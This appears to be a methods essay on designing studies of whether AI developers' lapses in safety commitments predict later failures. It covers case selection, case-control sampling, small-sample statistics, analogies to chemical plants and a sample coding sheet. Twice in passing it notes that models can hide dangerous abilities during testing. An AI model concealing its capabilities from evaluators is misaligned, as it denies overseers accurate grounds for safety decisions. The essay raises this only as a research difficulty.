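A developer with no failures may never have had an opportunity to fail. In *The Possibility Principle*, Mahoney and Goertz (2004) advise researchers who study cases where an outcome did not occur to choose only ones where it could have. We learn little about the causes of social revolutions from Canada in 1890, because one was hardly conceivable there. We would learn much more from a country that went through a severe political crisis and avoided a revolution.

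By the same principle, researchers should not credit a developer with honoring a burdensome threshold it has never reached. Credit of this kind inflated the White House scores on the commitment to label AI-generated audio and images. The 16 companies averaged 92.2%, but the eight that made models to generate audio or images averaged 83.9%.

Including untested developers can make lapses appear to predict failure when they don't. Suppose six of ten developers have reached a costly threshold. Three had lapses and three did not, and two in each group failed, so lapses made no difference. The other four developers never reached a threshold and have no recorded lapses because they promised so little. Including them leaves the failure rate at two in three among developers with lapses but lowers it to two in seven among those without, so lapses seem to more than double the risk.

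This is a reason to doubt a criticism of the principle made in *Appendix F*, the notes on method for a study of government intervention. *Appendix F* argues that irrelevant cases mostly obscure a real relationship, so any relationship that still shows up is probably stronger than it looks. That would be true here if the four untested developers had lapses. But developers with few commitments tend to have few recorded lapses, and they may also be less likely to have reached a threshold they set for themselves.

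*Appendix F* objects more strongly to how researchers decide where an outcome becomes possible. Mahoney and Goertz leave that cut-off to the researcher, who must justify it. For AI developers, the cut-off might be a commitment that would delay a flagship model by at least a month. Someone else could reasonably choose a week or a quarter, so the study should report whether its answer changes with the cut-off.

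A more serious difficulty is that developers usually decide for themselves whether they have reached a threshold. A company that never tests its models for hacking abilities will never find that they are dangerous, so a strict reading of the principle would exclude the most careless developers from the comparison. Models can also hide dangerous abilities during tests. Researchers could use an outside standard instead. If one developer treats a certain hacking score as a reason to stop, any competitor whose model reaches that score in an independent test has faced the same choice, whatever its own policy requires.

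### Comparing similar developers

Even among developers that reached a threshold, those with lapses may differ from the others in ways that matter more than the lapses do. A developer with more capable models reaches more thresholds, and one that publishes more reveals more of its lapses. A fair study would compare developers with similarly capable models that publish about as much as each other.

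A fair comparison uses what *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research* (Seawright and Gerring, 2008) calls "most similar" cases, which differ in the suspected cause but are otherwise as alike as possible. The paper also explains why picking a few cases at random is a poor alternative. A computer drew 500 random samples of five cases each from a population in which a variable ranged from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.5. The sample averages centered on 0.5, but individual samples were typically off by about 0.13, compared with about 0.009 for samples of 1,000 cases. A random five of the 12 developers on Epoch's list could easily include neither OpenAI nor Anthropic.

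OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would make a reasonable group, since all three train very capable models and scored between 77% and 83% in the White House study. DeepSeek and Alibaba might make another if a wider rule included them. Matching quickly reduces the number of cases, though. Ten developers might provide only three or four close pairs, and both members of a pair may have lapses.

Matching on disclosure can also remove the effect that researchers want to study. If the lapse is a missing safety report, two developers that publish the same amount will often have the same number of missing reports, leaving nothing to compare. Matching on how much outsiders could have discovered without the developer's help would be better. For example, two developers could count as similar if the same independent laboratory had tested their models, or if both had to report incidents to the same regulator.

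### Sampling failures and non-failures

When failures are rare, examining every firm that didn't have one wastes effort. A case-control study starts with the firms that failed, adds a sample of those that did not, and compares the two groups' earlier records. Disaster case histories also start from known failures, but they leave out this comparison.

*Predicting and Confirming the Effectiveness of Systems for Managing Low-Probability Chemical Process Risks* (Rosenthal, Kleindorfer and Elliott, 2006) proposed such a study for American chemical plants. Many safety experts believed that poor management causes most major chemical accidents, but nobody had a tested way to identify badly managed plants in advance. The 15,430 plants required to report to the Environmental Protection Agency had 1,970 chemical accidents in five years, or about one per plant every 40 years. The average plant had about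 three reportable worker injuries every year. A plant's own record therefore shows fairly soon whether it is preventing injuries, but can't show whether it is preventing chemical accidents.

Earlier researchers tried to get around this by studying a few plants closely. One European study covered only six sites and found no reliable link between its management scores and the sites' accident data. Other studies relied on accidents that workers reported in surveys. Rosenthal and colleagues also worried that companies that volunteer for safety studies are better than average. They quote another researcher, who observed that analyses of a plant's first major accident usually found faults in how the plant managed safety. The plant's clean record before the accident was therefore not proof of good management.

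Their design had four steps:

1. Take the agency's full list of plants, so that the population is known.
2. Draw 100 plants at random from those that recently had a certain kind of accident.
3. Find 100 plants without such an accident that match them in processes, chemicals and regulation.
4. Give both groups the same safety survey or audit, and see which answers differ.

Rosenthal and colleagues suggested following the same plants for another five years. This is important because a survey taken after an explosion may partly measure how employees feel about the explosion. They cited some reassuring evidence that offshore oil workers who had been in an accident gave similar answers to those who had not. At the average rate, though, 200 plants would have only about 25 accidents in five years. They acknowledged that 100 plants per group was arbitrary and that weaker predictors might need more.

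The imaginary world B, in which lapses do help predict disasters, shows what this kind of study can recover. Nine of the ten firms that failed had lapses. Suppose researchers sample 40 of the 990 firms that did not fail and find lapses at four:

| | Failed | Did not fail (sample) |
|---|---|---|
| Lapses | 9 | 4 |
| No lapses | 1 | 36 |

The odds ratio is (9 × 36) ÷ (1 × 4), or 81, the same as in the full population, although the researchers have examined only 50 firms instead of 1,000. The figure would vary by chance, since a sample of 40 could easily contain anywhere from one to eight firms with lapses. The odds ratio would then be between 36 and 351, which is imprecise but clearly different from the 1 they would expect in world A.

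Nine of the table's 13 firms with lapses failed, or 69%, but the absolute risk of failure for such firms in world B is 8.3%. Failure looks more common in the table because the sample includes every firm that failed but only 4% of those that didn't. Researchers who know that percentage can correct for it. Each sampled firm that didn't fail represents about 25 such firms, so the four with lapses represent 99. Adding the nine that failed makes 108, and 9 out of 108 is 8.3%. If researchers don't know how many firms they sampled from, they can report the odds ratio but not the absolute risk.

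This design would save little work in comparing AI developers, because researchers can study all ten or twelve. It would be more useful for comparing release decisions, which are more numerous and take a long time to code. Researchers could match each decision in which a developer bypassed or weakened a commitment with decisions in which other developers kept a similarly burdensome one. They would still have to account for several decisions coming from the same company.

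### What ten developers can show

Suppose a study follows all these rules and includes ten developers that have reached a costly threshold, five of which had lapses. Three developers fail, and all three had lapses. This looks like strong support for judging developers by their lapses.

But there are 120 ways to pick three developers out of ten, and in ten of them all three belong to the group with lapses. So if lapses had nothing to do with failure, all three failures would still fall in that group 8.3% of the time. Researchers usually want that figure to be below 5%, and no result with only three failures could get it that low here. With four failures, all in the group with lapses, it would be 2.4%.

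The result also depends on every coding decision. If coders decide that one of the three failures occurred at a developer without lapses, the split becomes two to one. Chance alone would produce a split at least that favorable half the time.

A more likely problem is that nearly every developer has lapses. If nine of the ten do, there is a 70% chance that three failures would all be among those nine even if lapses had nothing to do with failure. Since almost no developers would be free of lapses, the study would need to compare developers with serious lapses to those with minor ones, or developers with many lapses to those with few.

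Some people would object that a 5% standard is too strict for a decision that can't wait. Evidence can be useful without being conclusive. Suppose that under one theory every developer has a 30% chance of failing, while under another the chance is 50% for developers with lapses and 10% for those without. Three failures among the five with lapses and none among the others would be about eight times as likely under the second theory. Someone who had considered the theories equally plausible should then strongly prefer the second. But if coders moved a single failure to the other group, the evidence would slightly favor the first theory, so conclusions from so few companies deserve little confidence, however one calculates them.

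A perfect record among a few developers is also weak evidence that failures are rare. If none of ten developers failed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 26%, because at that rate all ten would keep their commitments about 5% of the time. If only four of the ten had reached a threshold where keeping their commitments required a sacrifice, the upper limit would be about 53%. Counting the six untested developers as successes would therefore cut the upper limit by about half and make the industry look more trustworthy than the evidence supports.

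Including more developers would help, but a convincing study would need far more than exist. If lapses doubled the failure rate from 20% to 40%, researchers would need about 80 developers with lapses and 80 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The drafters of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice expected it to apply to only about five to 15 companies, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

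Measuring each AI developer in more detail may be more realistic than finding more developers to study. Rosenthal and colleagues describe a safety survey at 12 plants belonging to one company, where plants with better scores had fewer injuries over three years (a correlation of −0.87). Twelve plants were enough because the link was very strong and each plant had an injury rate, which contains much more information than whether it had a disaster. A study of AI developers could similarly record how many weeks a developer waited, or what share of its costly commitments it kept. This would use more information about each developer, though the developers would still not be independent of each other.

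### Borrowing firms from other industries

There are too few AI developers for a fair comparison, so researchers could add companies from industries with longer records. Thousands of chemical plants, mines and investment firms have had both lapses and failures. But a lapse in those industries may not indicate the same risk as a lapse at an AI developer.

Stelling and colleagues based their criteria on risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, so they evidently think some of those lessons apply to AI. But they also list several ways AI is different. Other industries improved gradually by learning from accidents, while some AI accidents could be irreversible. AI abilities can improve quickly and unpredictably, possibly before safeguards exist. Models might conceal what they can do. And the expected rewards are so large that competition may push companies to put speed before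 safety.

These differences could change the link in either direction. Strong competition might make even a careful company abandon an expensive promise, so a clean record would be less reassuring than at a refinery. On the other hand, most of the violations at mines and refineries broke the law, while many AI commitments are voluntary, and breaking a voluntary promise doesn't show that a company would break the law.

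The most useful companies from other industries would be those that also had to choose between following their own safety rules and making a large profit. Researchers could look for refineries whose rules required them to shut down a unit for inspection when fuel prices were high, and check whether those with earlier lapses were more likely to keep the unit running. Counting refineries with late paperwork and later fires would again mix accidents with decisions. An airline that has to ground aircraft during its busiest season would also be suitable. The possibility principle applies to these companies too, so a refinery that never faced such a choice would not count.

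DuPont's experience in the 1980s suggests how much competitive pressure can affect safety. Rosenthal and colleagues quote an insider's account of the years from 1985 to 1988, when the chemical company restructured to become more competitive and managers assumed that safety would take care of itself. In one of its most safety-conscious departments, injuries that caused lost workdays rose from one or two a year to ten in the first half of 1987. The department's record from before the restructuring would have been a poor guide to the injuries that followed. But this is a single case, and it was told because things went wrong.

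Researchers could test whether borrowing evidence from other industries works before relying on it. They could measure the link between lapses and costly failures at refineries, then use it to predict which airlines would have such failures. If the predictions are poor, researchers would have little reason to expect better ones for AI developers. If the link is similar in several very different industries, it would be a sensible starting point for AI, which researchers could then adjust using a few results from AI developers. Simply pooling all the companies would be a mistake, because a thousand refineries would outweigh ten AI developers and the result would mostly describe refineries.

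### A sample coding sheet

Coders would fill in one sheet for each decision. The example uses OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

| Entry | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for inclusion | The rule that brought the developer into the study | OpenAI had trained models with over 10<sup>25</sup> calculations |
| Decision | What the developer decided, and when | Released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 |
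| Commitment | The exact text in force six months earlier | Safeguards during development and before release for any model at the "Critical" level |
| Threshold | Whether the commitment applied, and who judged this | Treated as applying, because OpenAI could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability |
| Cost of keeping it | Time, money or market position | A longer delay to a flagship model |
| Earlier lapses | Type, severity, date and date made public | Containment failure in the Hugging Face breach; serious; July 2026 |
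| Breach rate | Breaches divided by commitments that could have been breached | Needs a full count of OpenAI's commitments |
| Chance of discovery | Outside tests, legal reporting duties and press attention | High |
| Outcome | Kept, delayed, rewritten, bypassed or impossible to tell | Impossible to tell from public evidence |
| Coders | Who coded each entry, what they knew, and whether they agreed | One pair for lapses and another for the outcome |

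Researchers shouldn't drop cases with uncertain outcomes, because that would remove the developers with the vaguest promises from the study. They could instead run the analysis twice, first counting every uncertain case as a promise kept and then as a promise bypassed. With only ten developers, two or three uncertain cases could reverse the result.
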